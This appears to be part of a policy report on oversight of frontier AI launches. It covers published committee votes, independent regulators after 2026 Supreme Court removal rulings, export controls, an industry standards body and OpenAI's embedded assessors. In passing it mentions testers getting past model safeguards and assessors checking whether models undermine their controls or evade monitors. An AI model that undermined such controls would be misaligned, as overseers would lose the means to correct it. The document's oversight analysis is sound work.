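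Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings, so that anything affecting everyone equally would cancel out. Newer members should react more strongly to publicity because they have more of their reputation still to make. Relative to experienced members, they used more numbers and covered more topics than before when discussing the economy. But they spoke up less often in discussions of interest rates, where they also covered fewer topics and used less of the language that goes with dissent. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Federal Reserve, had described the same caution in young, career-minded presidents with a family to feed.

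The newer members also gained influence, since Greenspan and others became more likely to take up the topics they raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. Their findings are good evidence that newer members brought more useful information. But they don't show that the committee chose better interest rates, because a well-prepared committee can still make a mistake if the member who notices it stays quiet.

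Members might also have moved their real discussions elsewhere. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that the chair visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues found even stronger effects among the presidents of the regional banks, who worked in other cities and had fewer chances for such conversations. These conversations therefore probably don't explain the findings, although members may still have had some of their arguments in private.

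### What AI developers publish

The system card is the document most like a central bank's report. A developer publishes it with a new model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards. System cards and Anthropic's Risk Reports can contain a lot of evidence, but they mostly present a company's conclusion. Readers usually can't tell who made the decision or whether anyone responsible for it disagreed.

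California's Senate Bill 53, the state's main law on frontier AI, makes some of this reporting compulsory. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

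The act also requires a developer to justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, so critics can compare the stated reason with later events. But the act doesn't specify how detailed the justification must be, and the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. In May 2025, before the act existed, Anthropic stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders and called the change a minor revision. A developer that considered such a change minor today might publish no justification. The act also doesn't require a record of votes or dissents.

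### A launch decision statement

A safety committee could fill this gap by publishing a short statement for each decision. The example below is invented and assumes a committee of five.

| Part | What Kestrel's statement might contain |
|---|---|
| Question | Do Kestrel's safeguards meet the 3 March version of the framework for a model above the High threshold for biology, so that paying customers can use it? |
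| Evidence | Nineteen of 20 testers failed to get past the safeguards. They had two weeks each. The statement also gives the strongest evidence against release. |
| Vote | Four to one for release, with names. Management recommended release without conditions. |
| Dissents | One member would wait three weeks, because the method that worked needed little skill and others could copy it. |
| Conditions | No more than 1,000 customers until an outside reviewer confirms that the developer has fixed the weakness. |
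| Redactions | Two paragraphs on how the successful tester got through, which could help an attacker. |
| Date of full release | The redacted paragraphs when the fix is complete, unless the method still works on other models. The record of the decision meeting after two years. |

The question put to the committee has to specify a version of the framework, so that nobody can later judge the decision by a looser text. Including management's recommendation lets readers see when the committee went against it. Members who vote yes should also be able to record reservations, because the Federal Reserve's transcripts contained far more disagreement than its votes did.

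The committee should publish the statement before the launch, when customers and regulators can still react. In an emergency like the one at the hospitals, publishing one page that day and the rest within a week would be enough. Announcing a decision to hold a model back may tell rivals about an unreleased product, so the committee could publish the number of such decisions every quarter and the full statements six months later. If it published only its approvals, outsiders would never learn what it had stopped.

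Statements become more useful as they accumulate. If the committee approved Kestrel when one tester in 20 got through but held Merlin back for the same result, it would have to explain the difference. Tucker values published reasons partly because they push officials to treat similar cases alike.

### Secrets, lawsuits and writing for the record

Bank supervisors have long insisted that they cannot publish what they know about a particular bank because it might cause a run. Tucker calls the result a "trust us" regime, in which legislators can't hold supervisors to account until a bank fails. AI safety could easily become another such regime. A detailed account of how a tester got past Kestrel's safeguards would help the next attacker, but security can also be a convenient excuse for hiding an embarrassing result.

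Senate Bill 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The Federal Reserve's delay is also five years, but the act doesn't require developers to publish the full text afterwards. A fixed release date, with someone outside the company approving any extension, would discourage unnecessary redactions. Before the release, a few legislators or officials with security clearance could read the full version. Two years may be long enough to withhold most AI secrets, since developers replace models quickly, but some methods of attack will work on newer models too.

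Lawsuits give a company another reason to say little. Suppose one member warns that Kestrel's weakness is easy to exploit, the other four vote for release, and someone exploits it. The dissent would be the victims' best evidence, so the company's lawyers would probably press the member to soften it. A legislature could tell courts not to treat a dissent alone as proof of negligence, while letting victims use the evidence behind it. Silence is also risky, and publishing a warning makes it harder to accuse the company of hiding it. The California act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's lawsuit against OpenAI includes a claim about misleading safety statements.

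Members may also start writing for the record, as the Federal Reserve's did. The Bank of England tries to limit this by separating its discussions from the meeting at which members decide. Since a review in 2014, it has kept the discussions private and committed to publishing transcripts of the decision meeting after eight years. A safety committee could do the same and publish its evidence in full, since publicity seems to improve preparation.

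The Federal Reserve's experience also suggests changing the order of speaking. Its policymakers conformed in the discussion of interest rates, which Greenspan opened by stating his own view. Members of a safety committee could instead write down provisional votes before they meet, and the chair could speak last. Hansen and colleagues did not test either idea, but both would be easy to adopt.

Private discussion also makes it easier for managers to pressure committee members. Drechsel could estimate the effect of Nixon's pressure on the Federal Reserve only because the president's daily schedules recorded his meetings and calls. A launch decision statement could therefore list every contact about the model between managers and committee members since testing began, even if it left out what they said.

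## A public authority outside the developer

A developer's own safety committee always depends on someone in the company to choose its members or pay its staff. A legislature could instead give a public authority the final say on launches. A chief executive who wanted to release Osprey could still lobby or sue the authority, but could not dismiss its members.

A government could dismiss the authority's officials, and governments face temptations too. They want growth before the next election and a lead over rival countries, and their armed forces want the most capable models. McCallum's objection, that delegation only relocates the temptation, therefore applies to the state as well. A government interfering with its central bank usually wants lower interest rates, but one interfering with an AI authority might want either to get a dangerous model released or to punish a developer it dislikes,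 so independence would protect developers as well as the public.

### Sunstein's commission

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) offers sixteen tentative notes on what an American authority might look like. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, proposes a five-member commission that could investigate, make rules, require regular reports and fine companies. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably subject to court review. He isn't sure whether it should license models.

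Under licensing, Kestrel could not launch until the commission was satisfied. The approval right promised to OpenAI's safety committee has the same advantage. The developer could ignore a commission that could only advise.

Sunstein prefers a board to a single head because a board deliberates more and brings in more perspectives. It can also be harder to pressure. Suppose each member independently has some chance of giving in to pressure to approve Osprey.

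| Chance that each member gives in | A single head approves | Three of five approve | Four of five approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 34% |

A majority vote helps only if most members would resist pressure. It makes matters slightly worse if most would give in, as they might if one president had appointed them all.

Long, staggered terms make it less likely that a president can appoint a majority of members in one four-year term. With five members on seven-year terms, a seat falls vacant about every 17 months, so a president can fill two or three in four years. With ten-year terms, a seat falls vacant every two years, so a president fills two in four years and gains a majority only in a second term. The Federal Reserve's seven governors have 14-year terms, which also produce one vacancy every two years. This works only if the president cannot dismiss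 members early.

If the commission needs a new budget every year, whoever approves the budget can also use it to pressure the commission. Sunstein suggests that AI companies might pay for the commission, though he is unsure about this too. Congress would have to fix the fee by law so that companies couldn't pressure the commission by withholding payment.

### Why most American regulators lost their protection

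The US Congress could once protect the members of such a commission from dismissal, but the Supreme Court largely ended that in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition. Its five members served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

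The justices held, by six votes to three, that the restriction on dismissal was unconstitutional, and overruled a 1935 decision that had allowed it. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to voters for how officials use it and must therefore be able to dismiss those officials. The FTC writes binding rules, enforces them in its own hearings and sues companies, and the majority considered all three executive powers.

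The majority also doubted that independent agencies escape politics. It argued that an agency protected from the president often just becomes more dependent on Congress. This is also a reasonable objection to the central bank model, since someone always has influence over an insulated body. But it matters who has that influence and how fast they can use it. A president can dismiss a commissioner the day before a launch, whereas Congress usually needs months to pass a law.

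The ruling covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) warns that similar protections at dozens of other agencies now look precarious. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court* lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of Sunstein's precedents, among the bodies that Congress created on this pattern.

### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

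The same day, however, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025 over allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before taking office. No president had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

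The justices decided the case on narrow grounds. The president can remove a governor only "for cause", and before dismissing her he had to explain the evidence and give her a way to respond and a deadline. A social media post telling her to resign did not meet that standard. The justices did not decide whether the allegations were true or serious enough, and Trump may try again with a proper procedure. But they said the threshold for cause is substantial. It depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties, because otherwise a president could use any past mistake as a pretext.

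The opinion's history of central banking resembles an account of time inconsistency. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became nearly worthless. To restore its credit, Congress had to "tie its own hands" by giving the power to create money to another institution, so it set up the Bank of North America. Alexander Hamilton later wanted private directors for the First Bank of the United States so that it could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". After President Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank in 1832, the country went about 80 years without a central bank and suffered repeated financial panics.

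But the constitutional exception depends on this history. A convincing argument about commitment would probably not be enough, because Congress could make the same argument for many agencies. The three dissenters in Slaughter's case asked why only bodies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the general rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far. It suggests that courts may look for founding-era precedents before allowing others, but AI regulation has none.

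Congress could try to get around this by placing the AI commission inside the Federal Reserve, but in a footnote to the Cook opinion, the justices declined to endorse giving the bank new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

### What Congress could still build

The table applies the reasoning in Slaughter's case to the powers that Sunstein discusses. Neither ruling mentions AI, so the answers are inferences.

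| Power | Could Congress protect the members from dismissal? |
|---|---|
| License or block models | Probably not, because this applies a law to private companies |
| Write binding rules | Almost certainly not |
| Impose fines or sue | Almost certainly not |
| Issue emergency orders | Probably not |
| Investigate and report to Congress | Possibly, because the justices left this open |

An American authority can therefore probably have members with secure tenure or the power to stop a launch, but not both. Congress could divide the work. A body with secure members, answering to Congress, would examine Kestrel and publish its findings, and an agency under the president would decide whether to allow the launch. The president could still get a dangerous model approved, but only by publicly going against the findings. This resembles Lohmann's override, which is available but politically damaging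 to use. The arrangement is weakest when a developer refuses to hand over its test results. Forcing it to comply might itself count as an executive power, so the body might need Congress to issue a subpoena.

Sunstein thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that Congress could make his commission independent. He suggests that the president might instead publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. No court could enforce this promise, but he thinks it could still matter. In Jensen's model, it would slightly raise φ, the cost of changing the terms of delegation. But a promise is an odd basis for an institution meant to make promises credible, and the next president would not have made it.

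The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate can also refuse to confirm a president's nominees, and that Congress can require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. Requiring four votes out of five would make Osprey's approval much less likely if most members were independent-minded. But a president who can dismiss the members who vote no could, with the Senate's agreement, replace them with people who will vote yes.

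The effect of requiring a minimum number of members depends on whether a launch needs approval. Suppose the commission needs four members to act and the president dismisses two. If Osprey needs a licence, it has to wait for the Senate to confirm a replacement. If Osprey may launch unless the commission objects, the commission can no longer stop it. Licensing is therefore safer against a president who wants weaker safeguards, but it would let a president who is hostile to developers freeze every release by leaving seats empty. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on labour disputes, could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had dismissed a member and left it with too few.

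### How the US testing centre lost its distance from the White House

The US Commerce Department already has a small body that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It relies on developers' cooperation and cannot stop a launch.

CAISI never had much legal independence, and in 2026 it lost some of its practical independence. In April the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of starting. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute became acting director. Cukierman and colleagues treated even one change of central bank governor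 every four or five years as a possible warning sign.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order. The centre kept testing models internally. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The following month, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* described a request for the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two unnamed former officials, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

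None of this shows that the White House wanted weaker safety standards. Cairncross had pushed for security to count for more in testing, while David Sacks, another adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment. Some people also hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more influence and money. But since the centre stopped publishing its assessments, outsiders have had no way to check whether politics has affected its findings. The change in who it reports to would matter less if it still published them, because other researchers could compare them with their own.

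### The June 2026 export controls

The US government can interrupt access to a model without a dedicated AI regulator. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied even inside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5.

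The department relied on a law about emerging technologies and a rule about foreign military intelligence. Its two main steps were to treat an AI model as subject to export controls and to treat access to the model as an export, both of which Mondaq describes as novel. A government can thus use a broad old law to block a model's launch, even though no legislature debated that power and there is no standard for what a developer must do to pass.

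The order may have been justified. Officials apparently believed that someone had bypassed safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping attackers by identifying software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness, and that this should not lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that two days earlier the company had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the weakness, and the government may have had evidence that it could not share.

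The government was also in a separate dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting it on a supply-chain blacklist. This dispute makes the June order harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that the order was retaliation. If an authority with no stake in the dispute had issued the same order and explained it, Anthropic's critics and supporters might have agreed on what it meant.

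The procedure that the justices required for Cook would also suit emergency orders about AI. In a real emergency the authority could act first and follow the procedure within a few days, showing any secret evidence to a judge.

### The European and British bodies

The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers than CAISSI. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, require its developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act does not require a licence before launch, so Kestrel could be on sale before the Office had finished examining it.

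The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments. This gives the AI Office some protection from, for example, a government that wants lenient treatment for its country's leading developer. The office has no similar protection from the Commission, which also wants a successful European AI industry. The European Central Bank is much better insulated. The treaties forbid it to take instructions from EU institutions as well as governments, and its board members serve eight-year terms that cannot be renewed. Weakening those guarantees would normally require every member state to agree.

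Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No statute gives it the power to inspect or block a model, so it depends on developers' consent. Its budget appears to be roughly $80 million a year, since its American counterpart, CAISI, is allocated $10 million, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the institute can have real authority without formal authority, because developers and ministers may follow its advice when it knows more than they do. But it can lose that authority quickly if a developer dislikes its findings and withdraws access.

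| | US: CAISSI | EU: AI Office | UK: AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | Commerce Department | European Commission | Science and technology department |
| Can it compel a developer to provide information? | No | Yes, through the Commission | No |
| Can it stop a model? | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it | No |
| Legal protection from its own executive | None | None comparable to a central bank's | None comparable to a central bank's |

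Britain could create a protected AI regulator more easily than the United States could. Parliament gave the Bank of England control of interest rates through an ordinary act in 1998, and it could create or abolish an AI regulator in the same way.

### Slow expertise and capture

Even a well-protected authority can fail if it doesn't understand the models it judges. CAISSI's whole allocation would pay for 18 people at the $555,000 salary that OpenAI advertised for its Head of Preparedness, with nothing left for computing. The ordinary federal pay scale ends just below $200,000. An authority that cannot hire enough specialists will tend to rely on the developer's own staff to interpret test results.

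The US aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. A congressional investigation later criticised the regulator for delegating too much and overseeing it too weakly.

Regulation is also slow. A federal rule often takes more than a year to write because the agency has to publish a draft and consider comments, while developers replace their models every few months. Sunstein's emergency powers would help in a crisis but are poorly suited to routine launches. It would be better to set the pass mark for safeguards in a rule and let staff update the attacks that testers use. The authority should also let developers keep improving an AI model while they wait for a decision, as Qi's model of release races suggests.

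Capture means a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Companies can also use a regulator against each other. According to public reports cited by Mondaq, the June order came after another American company warned senior officials. That warning may have been correct, but an authority would need to test such claims itself before acting on them.

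Protecting officials from dismissal by politicians can make capture harder to correct, because a new president could not remove a commissioner who had become too friendly with developers. Cook's case suggests a compromise in which taking favours from a developer would be grounds for dismissal but refusing to approve a launch would not. The authority could also ban its staff from owning developers' shares and make them wait two years after leaving before they join a developer. The wait would deter some of the engineers the authority most needs, so it might have to keep paying them during that time.

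## Industry bodies and outside assessors

A developer's own safety committee depends on the company, and a public authority depends on a government with its own temptations. Private bodies that developers fund, hire or admit to their offices offer a middle course. They can draw on the industry's expertise without working for any one company, but developers can usually stop paying them or letting them in. What they can achieve depends on whether they can see the evidence, publish their findings and stop a launch.

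### How American brokers regulate themselves

The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that oversees American brokerage firms. It writes rules, inspects firms' records and punishes misconduct. The firms fund it through fees, and most can't stop paying and leave, because federal law generally requires firms that deal with the public to be members.

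FINRA's power to close a business relies on the government's authority. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, supervises FINRA, approves most changes to its rules, and can overturn its punishments. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm until the SEC had had a chance to review the decision.

Public members must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) notes a lingering worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities. For example, public members who hope to work for brokers later might favor the industry, even though they hold most of the seats.

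### Plans for an AI version

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body patterned on FINRA. Developers would submit each model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. That condition would not necessarily prevent a developer from releasing a model that failed the tests, so the plan's strength would depend on what happened after a failure.

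Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose three authors include former technical officials from two federal agencies, calls the FINRA model reasonable but says the most important details are missing. It compares developers paying for their own evaluation to companies paying the credit-rating agencies of 2008 to rate their debt. It would let industry pay for shared testing tools but not for defining what "safe" means. Kestrel's developer could help pay for the computers that run a test, for example, but not for the people who set the pass mark. The article also warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies.

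On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), they had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

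The body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. In late September the founders were still considering candidates for chief executive, and nobody had said what the body could do to a developer that broke its rules. FINRA can discipline brokers because they have to belong to it. If the Standards Authority objected to Osprey, the developer could apparently leave and launch anyway, though this would cause it some embarrassment.

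### Slowing down together

The same companies were also discussing whether to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. A developer loses little ground if it admits evaluators and its rivals don't, which isn't true of slowing down. According to Stan, Altman told the UN Security Council eleven days later that OpenAI would slow down, and he called for national and international standards.

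Outside evaluators could also help answer Karnofsky's objection that companies can't see what their rivals are doing. In spring 2026 METR spent a month testing unreleased models at four developers at once. An evaluator with that access could confirm to each developer that the others were keeping their promises, without revealing the others' secrets. Nobody seems to have given METR that job, and developers would have to trust it a great deal.

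Rivals that agree to delay their products may break competition law. Courts have sometimes protected financial firms' joint rules from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises those rules. A Standards Authority without government oversight would have a weaker case for that protection, so it may have the most difficulty coordinating delays, where companies most need coordination.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

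Embedded assessors are outside researchers who work inside a developer and use its internal systems. Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The same objection applies to Hassabis's 30-day review. Apollo also argues that risk depends on a company's procedures as well as its models. An outsider who receives only the finished model can't see whether anyone reads the monitoring system's alerts.

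After Anthropic's announcement, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 29 September, OpenAI and five other technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

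On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented the assessors as supporting its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Much of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend.

| Assessor | What it examines | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
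| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December, with no fee |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

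Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff will use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the working text that models write before they answer. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and it decides on any request for more access. Transluce writes its own report but can't publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI may ask it to remove non-public information. Transluce can tell readers what OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

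Apollo's team can look at training data, intermediate versions of models and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. OpenAI can withhold material for security or to protect intellectual property. It may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work "meta-transparency". This right gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often, since each refusal may appear in the final report.

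### The dispute over access

Critics say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who has noticed something wrong may well decide to say nothing.

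That employee would also know that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with an outside safety group. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. He calls the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. Both men may judge OpenAI harshly because it had just fired them, but Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

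Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose capable assessors. He mainly objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The assessors may therefore learn how well a monitoring system works but not whether managers overrode it to meet a launch date, which is the question that matters for time inconsistency.

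Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it is not neutral, but its article shows why assessors need enough time. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at first and six in total. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than that of human researchers.

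OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. There are decent reasons to limit access at first. A researcher who can read every message at OpenAI this month could work for a rival next year, and internal messages contain customers' secrets and employees' personal affairs. Some restrictions are therefore justified, but Altman could have foreseen these risks when he made the promise. He made it under public pressure after the Hugging Face attack and had to carry it out two months later, when giving outsiders access had become inconvenient. That resembles the pattern in the monetary model, although he may simply not have thought the promise through.

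Anthropic made the original pledge but does not appear to have published comparable terms for embedded assessors. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether its terms are more generous than OpenAI's.

OpenAI's terms could already be compared with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and others signed on 18 September. Many signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from wider access, but most of the conditions are ones any auditor would want.

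| Minimum condition | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have editorial control and no significant other business with the developer, and their pay doesn't depend on their findings | Transluce largely meets this. Goodfire's work resembles a service to OpenAI |
| Several organisations cover a range of serious risks | Partly met: there are four, but they concentrate on alignment and monitoring |
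| Evaluators can publish evidence and speak freely to the board, with only narrow, temporary redactions | Partly met: Transluce can go directly to the board-level safety committee, but the limits on publication are broad |
| The developer can't punish evaluators for unwelcome findings, and their funding is secure | Transluce's announcement mentions no protection against retaliation |
| Access matches that of senior employees doing similar work | Not met |

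Transluce's chief executive signed the letter, but eight weeks later his organisation accepted less than the letter asks for. That may have been sensible, since six weeks of limited access will reveal more than no access would. The decision also shows how little bargaining power an assessor has when the developer can choose someone else.

### Seeing, publishing and stopping

The bodies in this table hold very different combinations of powers.

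| Body | Can it see the evidence? | Can it publish? | Can it stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA, for brokers | Yes, it can demand members' records | Yes, including its punishments | It can suspend or expel firms, subject to SEC review |
| Hassabis's proposed body | Yes, up to 30 days before release | Unsettled | Perhaps, once review is compulsory |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Unsettled | Unsettled | No announced power |
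| OpenAI's embedded assessors | What OpenAI agrees to show them | Yes, with restrictions | No |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Company board papers and Transluce's full report | No public evidence | Yes |

None of the bodies for AI clearly has all three powers, but two of them can combine theirs. Transluce will give its complete findings, including those on internal-only models, to OpenAI's safety committee, which can stop a release but probably lacks the staff to investigate one. Even without the power to stop a release, an assessor who reports directly to the committee could give it more of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, because the committee would depend less on what managers told it.

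For that to work, the assessor has to report before the decision. Transluce's six weeks of work have no announced connection to any launch, so the committee may receive the findings after the relevant models are already in use. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also see how test results affect release decisions. The committee could go further and require a current report from an outside assessor before approving any major release.

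### Assessors who want to be invited back

An assessor that takes no fee from a developer can still depend on it, because the assessor's research, reputation and future funding may all require access to the newest models. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep on good terms with AI companies.

Suppose an assessor has found a serious problem with Osprey. In this example, which uses invented numbers, another year of access is worth 10 to the assessor, and the public standing it would gain from a full report is worth 3. The developer has a 50% chance of inviting it back after a full report and a 90% chance after a softened one. The full report is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 3 = 8 to the assessor, and the softened report is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

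| Arrangement | Value of full report | Value of softened report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays and chooses | 8 | 9 |
| A levy pays, but developer still chooses | 8 | 9 |
| Developer chooses, but the state catches one softened report in five and withdraws the licence | 8 | 7.2 |
| State assigns the next job, with a 70% chance for this assessor whatever it reports | 10 | 7 |

In this example, a levy alone achieves nothing, because the developer can still punish an honest assessor by hiring a different one next time. Licensing works if the state catches softened reports often enough. Assigning assessors to developers works best, because an assessor's next job then doesn't depend on what it reports.

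Evidence from another industry also supports assigning assessors rather than letting companies choose them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much assignment achieved alone. Chimney emissions are also easier to recheck than an AI company's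 training run.

American states have begun to regulate AI audits. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and others, notes that California's Senate Bill 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and Illinois has also legislated on audits. Compulsory audits prevent a developer from avoiding scrutiny by not inviting auditors, but the developer will still favour a friendly auditor if it may choose. In California, Assembly Bill 1405 and Senate Bill 813 concern a register of AI auditors and standards for them. Governor Gavin Newsom has accelerated the state's laws on both subjects, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A register identifies auditors but does little to reduce the soft pressure on them.

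In November 2026, a panel of four experts that Newsom convened went further and recommended that California license auditors and withdraw the licences of those who lack independence or technical skill. It also asked the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself instead of letting companies hire them. Under the panel's proposals, state officials could order an emergency shutdown if a developer refused to contain a dangerous system, and developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The recommendations are not binding, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the shutdown power.

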